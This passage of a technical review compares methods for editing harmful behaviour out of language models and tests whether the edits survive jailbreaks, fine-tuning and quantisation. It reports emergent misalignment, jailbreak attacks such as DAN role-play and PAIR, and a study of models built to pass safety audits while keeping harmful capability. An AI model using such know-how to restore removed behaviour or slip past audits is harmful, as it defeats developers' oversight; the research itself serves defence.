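Ten examples made GPT-2 treated with circuit breakers more toxic than the original model, and had the same effect on Gemma treated with RMU. REPO kept most of its benefit in both models. It also resisted an improved suffix attack on GPT-2, which left REPO's toxicity score at 0.208 but raised DPO's to 0.660.

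Moving activations away from their old values therefore doesn't guarantee a durable edit. Circuit breakers and RMU may have done badly partly because they were designed for other purposes, circuit breakers to prevent harmful answers and RMU to remove hazardous knowledge. Neither reduced toxicity as much as REPO to begin with. Where each method changed the activations may also matter. On a sample prompt in GPT-2, REPO mainly changed the toxic tokens in the later layers, whereas circuit breakers changed whole layers and RMU's changes were scattered. The results may not carry over to chat models, because all these models are small text predictors without refusal training, and toxic wording is easier to measure than willingness to help with a crime.

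### Emergent misalignment and a shared direction

If narrow harmful training strengthens one general direction, removing that direction should remove the broad misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 on versions of Qwen 2.5 14B that they had fine-tuned on bad advice. At each of the 48 layers, they subtracted the mean activation over aligned answers from the mean over misaligned ones. Adding one of the resulting directions to the ordinary chat model's activations made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

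Removing the directions worked even better. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing each layer's own direction cut the share of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%, and removing a single direction cut it to 1%. Removing a direction taken from this model also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in another model, which was trained on dangerous sports advice with much larger adapters. So the two fine-tunes had at least partly strengthened the same thing.

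These interventions changed the activations while the model ran and left the saved weights unchanged. The 1% result is the better guide to what a weight edit might do, because removing one direction throughout the model has an equivalent weight edit, while removing 48 different directions does not.

One of the group's experiments did change the weights, in a model with a single rank-one adapter at layer 24. This adapter can write only one vector, B, to the residual stream. Projecting the misalignment direction out of B reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing the direction from the whole stream reduced it by 76% when done at layer 24 and by 98% when done at all layers. B had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, but the changes the two vectors caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42 with each other. Later layers apparently turn other parts of B into misalignment, so removing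 the direction from the adapter alone isn't enough.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a similar test on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, after updating all its weights on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction in a band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. Removing the model's own direction at every layer, which corresponds to a full weight edit, cut misaligned answers to 3.1%, but fewer of the answers were coherent. Again, they removed the direction at run time. The test used only one training run.

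A direction from a model trained on insecure code failed to reduce misalignment in the medical model. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from four kinds of harmful data, after correcting for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. The cosine similarity was 0.27 between code and medical advice, and 0.12 or less for the other pairs. They describe a partly shared set of directions, which fits this failed transfer better than the earlier successful one in the 14B models. That transfer was an easier case, between two LoRA fine-tunes on openly bad advice.

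Removing a direction that can cause misalignment doesn't necessarily reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt built another direction by telling the unmodified chat model to be evil or ethical and comparing its answers. Adding this direction at run time raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 11.5%. But removing it from the medical model, in the band where it had the strongest effect, left misalignment at 27.3%, no lower than before. An editor should therefore test removal directly instead of inferring its effect from adding the direction.

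The relevant part of a weight change can also be tiny. In one set of LoRA adapters trained on insecure code, the misalignment direction accounted for only about 0.07% of the total squared size of the changes to matrices that write to the residual stream. That is 3.7 times the share expected by chance in 5,120 dimensions, but an editor who ranked the directions in the weight change by size could easily miss it.

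### When steering away makes it worse

Drake and Eberstadt also intervened during training. While updating all the weights on bad medical advice, they subtracted a fixed multiple of the misalignment direction from the activations in a few middle or later layers. They switched this off before testing, so the finished models differed only in their weights from models trained without it. The models trained with the subtraction were more misaligned in all three training runs at each of two sizes, although one might expect them to be less so.

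The table brings together the main results on emergent misalignment. Rates for the training-time experiments are averages over three runs.

| Intervention | What differed at test time | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, medical advice: each layer's own direction removed | Activations | 11.25% → 0% |
| 14B, sports advice: medical model's direction removed | Activations | 20.2% → 4.5% |
| 32B, medical advice: own direction removed in some layers | Activations | 21.4% → 9.8% |
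| 32B, medical advice: direction subtracted during training | Weights | 19.2% → 28.4% |
| 7B, medical advice: direction subtracted during training | Weights | 24.2% → 49.7% |
| 32B, insecure code: direction projected out during LoRA training | Weights | 5.1% → 1.2% |

These rates include incoherent answers in the denominator, which understates the increase. Among coherent prose answers from the 32B model, misalignment rose from an average of 25.6% to 40.5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered the overall rate to 12.0%, so the increase doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general.

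Drake and Eberstadt propose that the weights learn to compensate for the subtraction. Suppose fitting the medical data requires a component of 5 along the misalignment direction. If the software keeps subtracting 4, training has to make the weights supply 9, and all 9 remain when the software stops. Adding the vector during training should do the opposite, since the software then supplies 4 and the weights need to learn only 1. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues adds a vector during training in this way to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted trait.

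Compensation doesn't explain why intervening during training helped with insecure code (the last row of the table). Drake and Eberstadt think the kind of data makes the difference. The insecure code examples aren't openly harmful, and strengthening an existing misaligned persona may be easier for a small adapter than learning exactly how to write insecure code. Blocking the persona would then force the adapter to learn a different solution. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so they think the misalignment direction is part of the solution itself and training tends to preserve it.

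Drake and Eberstadt present their account as an interpretation, and they have some evidence for it. Before training, pushing the activations towards the misalignment direction improved the model's predictions of insecure code more than of secure code, while a random direction had almost no effect. In models whose weights had all been updated, the direction mattered much more for predicting medical advice than for predicting insecure code. Across four kinds of harmful data, the more the direction mattered, the higher the misalignment rate, but this is a weak test because it has only four data points from one family of models.

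The two experiments also used different operations. The medical experiment subtracted a fixed amount of the direction, which the weights can offset by producing more of it. The code experiment projected the direction out at every step, which removes it however much the weights produce. The code experiment also trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, and projecting the direction out during training on medical data would help to separate them. For now, subtracting a harmful direction while a model learns from openly harmful data looks like a bad idea. Editing a finished checkpoint avoids the problem at first, because the weights are no longer being trained, but fine-tuning the edited model brings it back.

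## Tests of several methods on the same model

Most of the evidence so far comes from papers that compare an edit with others of its kind, and each paper uses its own models and prompts. A few studies test methods from different families on the same model, with the same questions and judge. The most detailed of these results come from two papers on hybrid methods. Both methods start from a direction in the activations, as representation inversion does, and turn it into rank-one changes to the weights.

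### Steer2Edit: a separate strength for each component

An ordinary projection edit uses one strength for every matrix. *Steer2Edit* calculates a separate strength for each attention head and each MLP neuron, and most of these strengths can be zero. For each block, the editor finds a unit direction v from the difference between the block's average outputs on answers that show the wanted behaviour, such as refusing, and on answers that don't. If a component has the matrix W and the average input μ, its importance score is

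g = cos(v, Wμ)

A positive score means that the component usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a negative score means that it usually pushes away. The strength b is then

b = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / c

The editor's settings determine t and c. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.2, a score of 0.5 gives a strength of 1.5, a score of −0.3 gives −0.5, and a score of 0.1 gives 0, so that component stays as it was. The change to the weights is

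ΔW = b·vkᵀ, where k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

Substituting for k gives ΔW = (b / ‖Wᵀv‖)·vvᵀW, which is the projection edit again with a strength that varies between components.

The results depended heavily on the choice of strengths. The main test used jailbreaks that add an optimised suffix to a harmful request. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 49.9% of these prompts before the edit and 88.2% after it. With t = 0, which spreads the edit over every component, the model refused almost none of them and lost most of its other abilities. With a hard cut-off that kept the same number of components, the refusal rate was only 41.3%.

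Even the successful edit lowered average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions from 35.5% to 28.0%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, and GSM8K accuracy from 48.3% to 26.9%. Run-time steering at a moderate strength reached 78.9% refusals and kept accuracy at 48.1%, so an operator who needs the model to do maths might reasonably prefer steering. The loss of accuracy depends on the model, though. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that also accepts images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

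Steer2Edit did better than steering on over-refusal. After editing, the 7-billion-parameter Llama refused 66.4% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 60.1%. When steering caused about as much over-refusal (65.8%), it raised the refusal rate on jailbreaks to only 60.5%.

The paper also compares the edit with full fine-tuning and with a rank-one LoRA, both trained on the data used to find the direction. Full fine-tuning increased refusals but often damaged other abilities, and the rank-one LoRA had hardly any effect. The LoRA result seems to contradict the finding in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that rank one is enough. The small training sets are a likely reason, so the result may not hold for a developer who has thousands of safety examples.

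AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts, also had no useful effect, with a refusal rate of 50.3%. It restricts the change to input directions that harmless prompts barely use. It also edited only one MLP block, whereas Steer2Edit could change every layer, so it's unclear from this test whether the restriction or the single-block edit caused the failure.

### Training-free task vectors

Perin and colleagues use a different formula to turn a direction into a weight change. Singular value decomposition splits W into simple parts, W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢrᵢᵀ. Part i responds to the input direction rᵢ with strength σᵢ and writes the output direction uᵢ. If v is the unit direction for a trait and μ is the average input to the matrix, the training-free task vector is

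T = v·qᵀ, where q = Σᵢ sign(μᵀrᵢ)·σᵢ·rᵢ

and the edited matrix is W + λT. A positive λ amplifies the trait and a negative λ suppresses it.

Suppose W has strengths 3 and 1 for the input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average input is μ = (2, −5). The second entry of μ is negative, so q = (3, −1). With v = (0.6, 0.8), the rows of T are (1.8, −0.6) and (2.4, −0.8).

The formula has three properties that make T behave like a task vector:

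- **Norm matching.** T is the same size as W, measured by the sum of squared entries. In the example, both sums are 10. Setting λ = 0.04 therefore means a change 4% as large as the matrix, whichever layer it is in.
- **Steering.** On the average input, T never pushes against v. Here qᵀμ = 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−5) = 11, so the output of T is 11v. Each part contributes σᵢ|μᵀrᵢ|, which can't be negative.
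- **Linearity.** Adding the vectors for two traits gives the same result as adding their directions first and then applying the formula.

The steering property is guaranteed only for the average input. In the example, the input (−2, 5) gives −11v, which pushes in the wrong direction. Rank-One Safety Injection has the same general form, with the average row of W in place of q, but it doesn't guarantee the property even for the average input. Linearity is exact only if both traits use the same μ. Perin and colleagues estimate μ separately from each trait's data, so linearity is approximate in practice.

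They edited only the output matrices of the attention blocks, in bands of 6 to 17 layers. Editing the MLP output matrices gave weaker control and less coherent text. In *Steer2Edit*, too, the best edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads. Attention edits may not work best when fine-tuning has put the behaviour somewhere else. The search in *function vectors as a model diffing tool* includes chunks of MLP blocks as well as attention heads, because a rank-one LoRA on an MLP matrix had caused the misalignment under study.

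### Suppressing one trait at a time

Perin and colleagues compared their method with Steer2Edit, run-time steering, ordinary task vectors and contrastive weight steering. For the methods that need fine-tuning, they trained copies of each model on its own answers, one for the task vector and two with opposite behaviours for contrastive weight steering.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. System prompts told them to show the trait, and each edit was supposed to stop them from complying. The table gives the judge's average score for the trait, from 0 to 100, so lower is better.

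| Model and trait | Unedited | Run-time steering | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering | Training-free task vector | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.42 | 58.67 | 8.59 | 1.64 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.53 | 79.13 | 26.02 | 3.26 | 1.85 | 5.31 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.06 | 53.65 | 32.29 | 24.91 | 14.62 | 5.31 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.85 | 12.77 | 24.46 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
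| Qwen, hallucination | 79.94 | 38.61 | 33.66 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 34.31 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.72 | 10.88 | 10.48 | 5.79 | 3.14 | 3.69 |

The training-free task vector has the lowest score in only two of the six rows, but it is the only method with no bad results. Its weakest result is on sycophancy in Llama, where only Steer2Edit does better.

Several of the low trait scores came with severe damage to the model. Contrastive weight steering nearly eliminated hallucination in Llama but left it with a GSM8K score of 0.30. It also eliminated the evil trait in Qwen, but the model's GSM8K score fell from 78.54 to 15.69. The judge still gave that model's answers an average of 86.57 out of 100 for coherence, so a coherence check alone would not have revealed the loss.

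The worst failure was Steer2Edit's edit against hallucination in Qwen. MMLU fell from 71.83 to 24.11, about the level of guessing, and GSM8K fell to 0.80. Coherence was 0.09 out of 100, so the trait score of 34.31 in the table is a judge's rating of incoherent text. Steer2Edit also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 4 to 6 points for every trait, while the training-free task vectors left it almost unchanged. The largest loss from the task vectors was 5.91 points on GSM8K, for hallucination in Qwen.

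Ordinary task vectors suppressed the traits less but never lowered the GSM8K score by more than two points, which suggests that they may have been applied too weakly. Perin and colleagues describe a search over strengths for every other method but not for this one. A larger λ might have removed more of each trait with an acceptable drop in GSM8K score.

### Stacking three edits

Developers usually want to suppress more than one trait, so Perin and colleagues also added the edits together. The table shows Llama with all three edits applied at once. The last column is coherence on the prompts for the evil trait.

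| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 68.26 | 77.10 | 90.72 |
| Run-time steering | 17.05 | 56.22 | 28.34 | 67.04 | 55.04 | 70.76 |
| Task vectors | 0.25 | 44.71 | 6.16 | 59.62 | 32.90 | 58.85 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0.00 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 61.39 | 1.52 | 63.99 |
| Training-free task vectors | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 68.36 | 79.15 | 70.89 |
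| Steer2Edit | 0.51 | 12.46 | 2.11 | 39.32 | 32.30 | 43.93 |

The differences between the methods are much clearer when several edits are combined than when each is applied alone. Ordinary task vectors interfered with one another, and the hallucination score rose from 26.02 with one vector to 44.71 with all three. Three Steer2Edit edits, each tolerable alone, together cut the MMLU score to 39.32. Combining the training-free task vectors preserved both ability scores, but coherence on the sycophancy prompts fell from 90.24 with the sycophancy edit alone to 61.14.

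Stacking edits may help partly because it increases their total strength. In Llama, the hallucination edit alone already reduced sycophancy from 92.06 to 50.57, so the stacked edits push in overlapping directions. The overlap is even greater in Qwen, where the hallucination edit alone reduced the evil score to 0.02 and sycophancy to 6.61. Adding the other two edits to Qwen is therefore a weak test of composition. It did lower the GSM8K score, from 72.63 with the hallucination edit to 69.60 with all three.

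### Is the comparison fair?

Perin and colleagues chose settings for every method by how well they amplified a trait, then reversed the sign of the edit. This can be unfair to a method whose effects are not symmetrical. For example, when Steer2Edit amplified hallucination in Qwen, coherence was 82.25 and the GSM8K score was 76.57, but reversing the same edit produced the gibberish described above.

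The algebra shows how this could happen. If an edit adds three times a component's existing output along v, amplification leaves four times the original amount. Subtracting the same edit leaves minus two times the original, so the component pushes strongly in the opposite direction. *Steer2Edit* describes a search that first discards settings that fail on 20 simple prompts, and this check would almost certainly have rejected the broken Qwen model. The ranking between the two hybrids is therefore uncertain, although the stacked results still favour the training-free task vectors.

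The weight edits' advantage over run-time steering is better supported. In the main comparison, steering acted on one layer while the weight edits covered several, so Perin and colleagues ran another test with both methods restricted to layer 16 of Llama. They tried a range of strengths and applied steering either after the attention block or after the whole layer. The weight edit still produced more of the trait for the same MMLU score. They suggest that it did better because it changes the weights rather than the activations directly. But steering also adds the same vector to every activation, while the weight edit changes activations by an amount whose size and even sign depend on the input. A run-time method that also varied its change with the input might do just as well.

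The effects were also much smaller on standard tests without the system prompts telling the model to show the trait. Llama's score on a test of moral judgement rose from 50.06 to 55.48, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 37.58% to 39.17%. Llama's sycophancy fell by about 3 points on questions about language research and philosophy and by 8 points on questions about politics. Qwen's sycophancy about politics didn't fall.

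Like most papers in this field, this one compares its own method with other people's. It tests suppression on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its tests on Gemma and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model measured only amplification. The paper does not test willingness to answer dangerous requests, or compare its method with pruning, circuit breakers or adapters trained to refuse.

### Task vectors and circuit breakers on a reasoning model

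In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests to test task vectors and circuit breakers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For both methods, they used 3,724 harmful questions with harmful reasoning and answers. They subtracted the task vector at full strength (λ = 1).

The paper's own method, SAFEPATH, fine-tunes the model to begin its reasoning about a harmful request with "Let's think about safety first". Training doesn't constrain what the model writes after that phrase. It used 80 examples and took about a minute and a half. In the table, lower values are better except in the last two rows.

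| Test | Unedited | Task vector subtracted | Circuit breakers | SAFEPATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, direct requests | 37.3 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails, direct requests | 36.2 | 46.0 | 62.2 | 7.7 |
| DAN role-play | 82.7 | 35.0 | 83.0 | 5.7 |
| PAIR rewriting | 95.0 | 88.8 | 93.8 | 26.3 |
| Mixed jailbreak templates | 50.8 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 2.0 |
| Requests in nine languages | 16.4 | 66.8 | 59.3 | 1.3 |
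| Prefilled reasoning | 18.1 | 31.3 | 51.7 | 8.6 |
| MATH500 accuracy | 90.4 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 53.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |

Circuit breakers do very well on StrongREJECT and very badly on BeaverTails, though both consist of direct requests. The judges may explain some of this difference, because incoherent text scores close to zero on StrongREJECT, whereas the classifier used for BeaverTails may flag it as harmful. Jeung and colleagues don't report coherence, which would help to test this explanation. Neither weight edit gave reliable protection. Averaged over the five jailbreaks, attack success was 52.6% for the unedited model, 49.4% after subtraction and 62.1% with circuit breakers.

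Subtracting the task vector also increased the time needed to run MATH500 from 3,694 to 35,673 seconds, which the accuracy scores don't reflect. The edited model was probably writing much longer answers, perhaps because it failed to end them. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the differences between the unedited model, the task vector and circuit breakers amount to one problem each, so they mean very little.

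Jeung and colleagues used the published settings for circuit breakers and report no search over strengths for the task vector, so both methods might do better with tuning. Still, the results show that settings that work on ordinary chat models may not work on a reasoning model, which generates a long stretch of reasoning that can lead it to comply with harmful requests.

### Circuit breakers as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

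A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer vector whose entries, called features, are mostly zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used one to find the features that change when someone wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. Their method, CC-Delta, shifts these features back while the model runs, without changing the weights. They compared it with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which trains a LoRA adapter to make the model answer safely while an optimiser disturbs its activations.

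The tests covered Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Circuit breakers generally came last, because the answers' fluency fell almost to zero in every model except Llama. Latent adversarial training made both Gemma models and Qwen safer than CC-Delta could. On Llama the two methods were about equally safe, but the latent adversarial training adapter did more damage to other abilities.

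The verdict on circuit breakers is harsher than the evidence justifies. Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on the models' answers to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are meant to produce either a refusal or broken text. Fluency makes up a third of the combined usefulness score, so the score counts an intended effect of circuit breakers as damage. The other two thirds, MMLU and a test of instruction following, are fairer measures of what users would lose. Chua and colleagues found little such loss in the same Llama and Qwen models.

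Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training also used about twice as much training data as the run-time methods, and Assogba and colleagues trained their circuit breakers for longer than the original paper recommends. Across all these studies, the results of circuit breakers vary so much with the model and training settings that a single published success rate is a poor guide to what a new user will get.

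### Pairings that remain untested

None of these studies tests all four families on the same model. Pruning is the largest gap, since none of them compares it with a task vector, a safety adapter or circuit breakers. *Steer2Edit* selects a few components but has no pruning baseline. None of the studies compares plain projection of a harmful direction out of the weights with the other families, or either of the two hybrids with circuit breakers. The earlier comparison by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tests a safety vector against corrections to a LoRA adapter, but only as repairs after fine-tuning.

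Llama 3.1 8B would be the obvious model for filling these gaps, because Orgad and colleagues pruned it, Perin and colleagues edited it and Assogba and colleagues trained circuit breakers on it. Their results on it can't be combined, since the three groups used different requests, attacks and judges.

The results in the last table can be compared only within a column. The Llama 3.1 figures are averages over the three single-trait edits. The two studies that include "run-time steering" use different methods for it. In the last two columns it is AUSteer, which scales selected units inside the model, at the setting that *Steer2Edit* gives as its best compromise. An empty cell means the study has no figure for that method.

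| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: trait score | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Reasoning Llama 8B: attack success | Reasoning Llama 8B: MATH500 | Llama 2 7B chat: jailbreaks refused | Llama 2 7B chat: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.0 | 77.1 | 52.6% | 90.4% | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Run-time steering | 63.8 | 76.1 | | | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Task vector | 22.3 | 76.1 | 49.4% | 85.8% | | |
| Contrastive weight steering | 9.9 | 51.7 | | | | |
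| Training-free task vector | 5.7 | 77.4 | | | | |
| Steer2Edit | 3.6 | 75.1 | | | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Circuit breakers | | | 62.1% | 86.0% | | |
| SAFEPATH | | | 8.8% | 84.0% | | |
| AlphaEdit | | | | | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| Pruning | | | | | | |
| Plain projection | | | | | | |

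## Checking whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed

The comparisons on a shared model tested each edited checkpoint without further changes. If an edit only suppressed a harmful behaviour, the model can pass every behavioural test while the ability to produce that behaviour remains in its weights. The behaviour can then return when users fine-tune or compress the model.

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models like this to see whether an auditor would notice. They trained versions of three small open models to refuse harmful requests as the originals do, but with activations close to those of a harmful model. Refusal and over-refusal barely changed, and jailbreaks showed no consistent difference. A classifier that reads activations rated the altered models as safe as the originals. But when the researchers fine-tuned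 the models on harmful examples, the altered ones complied with at least 80% of harmful requests within five training steps, while the originals took 10 to 25. The researchers don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, so the experiment shows that the usual tests can miss the problem, but not how often they do.

### Five tests and what they can show

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
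|---|---|---|
| Unseen jailbreaks | The ability remains, and users can reach it with a prompt | These prompts fail, though others may work |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Customers could undo the edit by accident | Accidental recovery is less likely |
| Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples | The edit probably suppressed the ability, if it returns faster than a model without it could learn it | The edit withstands an attempt of that size |
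| Compression | The edit depends on changes too fine to survive rounding or pruning | That compressed version is about as safe as the full one |
| Inspecting the activations | Harmful text still produces nearly the same activations, so the edit may act only near the output | The edit changed the model's internal processing, for better or worse |

Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning* that searching for harmful prompts can only give a lower limit on how badly a model might behave. Finding harmful behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find it.

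The test with harmful examples needs a comparison, because a capable model can learn new things from the examples. One solution is to divide the unwanted facts into two groups that reveal almost nothing about each other. The editor removes both groups, fine-tunes the model on one and asks about the other. If the model answers correctly, it must be using something that survived the edit. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test, fine-tuning on 80% of the facts and asking about the other 20%. It cites an earlier evaluation in which models edited with leading unlearning methods regained more than 88% of the lost accuracy.

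### How much comes back after relearning

In one of the first broad comparisons, Che and colleagues (2024) tested eight techniques for removing harmful abilities against five attacks that change the prompt and five that change the model's activations or weights. Fewer than 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods of the time. The attacks on activations and weights also helped to predict how well unfamiliar prompt attacks would work, although the predictions were usually too high. This makes them useful even to a company whose users can only send prompts.

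Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, offer a vocabulary for the possible outcomes. Let E(θ) be a model's accuracy on some task, θ₀ the original weights, θ' the weights after unlearning and θ_r the weights after relearning. Forgetting is reversible if

E(θ₀) − E(θ_r) ≈ 0

on the material the model was supposed to forget. It is catastrophic if E(θ₀) − E(θ') is also large on the material it was supposed to keep. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that isn't catastrophic.

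The main experiments tested six methods for making Yi-6B, an open model, forget scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single removal request, gradient ascent at the highest learning rate lowered accuracy on this material from 78.9% to 58.2%. Across the six methods, one round of fine-tuning on the material usually brought accuracy back to within about 3 points of the original.

The group then sent 100 removal requests one after another. The table shows the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

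| Learning rate | Accuracy on forgotten material: original → unlearned → relearned | Accuracy on retained material | Mean PCA distance: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

All three models looked ruined after unlearning, but two of them recovered completely. A small weight change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its internal processing intact, so a little training can repair them. The third model's forgetting was irreversible, but it had lost all its abilities, not just the ones unlearning was meant to remove.

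Privacy tests can also mislead here. Membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. After relearning, the ruined model scored 74.5 on this test, higher than the original model's 70.8, although it could hardly predict any of the text.

Jailbreaks, rounding the weights and giving examples in the prompt all failed to revive models that had collapsed but could still relearn through further training. An editor who ran only those tests would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Training on the forgotten material revived the models fastest, and in the main experiments as little as 10% of it was enough. Training on related or unrelated text also worked, but more slowly.

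### Measuring the change inside the model

The last column of the table comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. For each layer, Xu and colleagues take the two strongest directions in the original model and measure how far the activations have shifted in the plane they define. The mean PCA distance is the average of these distances over the layers. For example, shifts of (3, 4) and (0, 1) in a two-layer model are distances of 5 and 1, so the mean is 3.

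In these experiments, a small distance after unlearning was a useful warning that relearning would bring the behaviour back. The distance was about 10 for the two models that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't. These numbers varied a good deal between runs, and activations differ in size between models, so a threshold from Yi-6B might not apply elsewhere. A large distance can also result from general damage rather than successful removal. To tell the two apart, the editor has to measure the distance separately on material the model should keep.

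Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with a method that combines gradient ascent on unwanted text, ordinary training on retained text and WAGLE, which restricts the updates to influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because accuracy on retained material fell by a substantial 14 points and the relearning used none of the forgotten material. In a second version, which used half of the retained data for relearning, accuracy recovered from 37.8% to 46.9%. The method also resisted relearning on unrelated text in 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

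### Rounding and pruning the weights

Most people who run an open model on their own computer use a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight. Suppose the nearest permitted values are 0.5 and 0.6. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the edit disappears, but a change from 0.52 to 0.57 would survive because 0.57 rounds to 0.6.

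Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that 4-bit quantisation could bring back much of what a model had supposedly forgotten. 8-bit quantisation usually does less damage to the edit because it rounds more finely, allowing 256 values. Deleting a model's smallest weights, another common form of compression, can have a similar effect to 4-bit quantisation if the unlearning mostly changed those weights. The compressed model may still score well on general ability tests, which makes the failure easy to miss.

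Rounding failed to restore knowledge in the heavily altered models that Xu and colleagues tested, which fits this explanation, since larger changes are harder to round away. By the same reasoning, a weight set to zero should normally stay at zero after quantisation. A projection or a weak task vector spreads small changes over whole matrices, and these seem more likely to be rounded away. The safest course is to repeat the harm tests on every compressed version that the developer expects people to use.

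### Why relearning can be so fast

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for rapid relearning that is also based on principal components. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation in the activations, and each of the many minor components accounted for little. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning reversed those changes much more completely than it reversed changes to the minor ones.

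For a direction v, they measure

recovery = vᵀ(h' − h_r) / vᵀ(h' − h₀)

where h₀, h' and h_r are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. If the component along v goes from 10 to 2 and then back to 9, recovery is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10) = 0.875. Recovery was often above 0.9 along the dominant directions.

A simplified, linear analysis of training predicts this pattern:

recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

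Here σ² is the variation along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. When cT = 1, a direction with σ² = 4 recovers by 98%, and one with σ² = 0.04 by only 4%. By itself, the formula predicts only that recovery is delayed, because 100 times as many steps would also bring the weaker direction to 98%. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited training might not reliably restore the minor components, because different examples push them in conflicting directions.

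Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which shifts the training pressure towards the minor ones. It has been combined with existing methods, including RMU, which drives harmful activations towards a random point, and MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of MLP blocks perpendicular to their old values. It has also been combined with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients.

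The table gives accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning on the other 80% of the facts. The first two columns come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column covers the dates of twentieth-century events.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
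| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The combination in the last row is impressive because accuracy on hazardous biology was still close to guessing after relearning. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.3 points from the original 65.1. Most of the improvement came from CIR. In cybersecurity, adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy after relearning by 18.6 points, and adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6. When MCU was added to MLP Breaking without CIR, accuracy still returned to 52.0%.

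Xiao and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy rises after relearning, and in cybersecurity MCU cut that rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of the improvement came from a higher starting point, since the model scored 25.9% before relearning with MCU and 20.2% without it. As with the coloured digits earlier, a score clearly below guessing suggests that the model still has some of the information, so accuracy after relearning is a better guide than the size of the rise.

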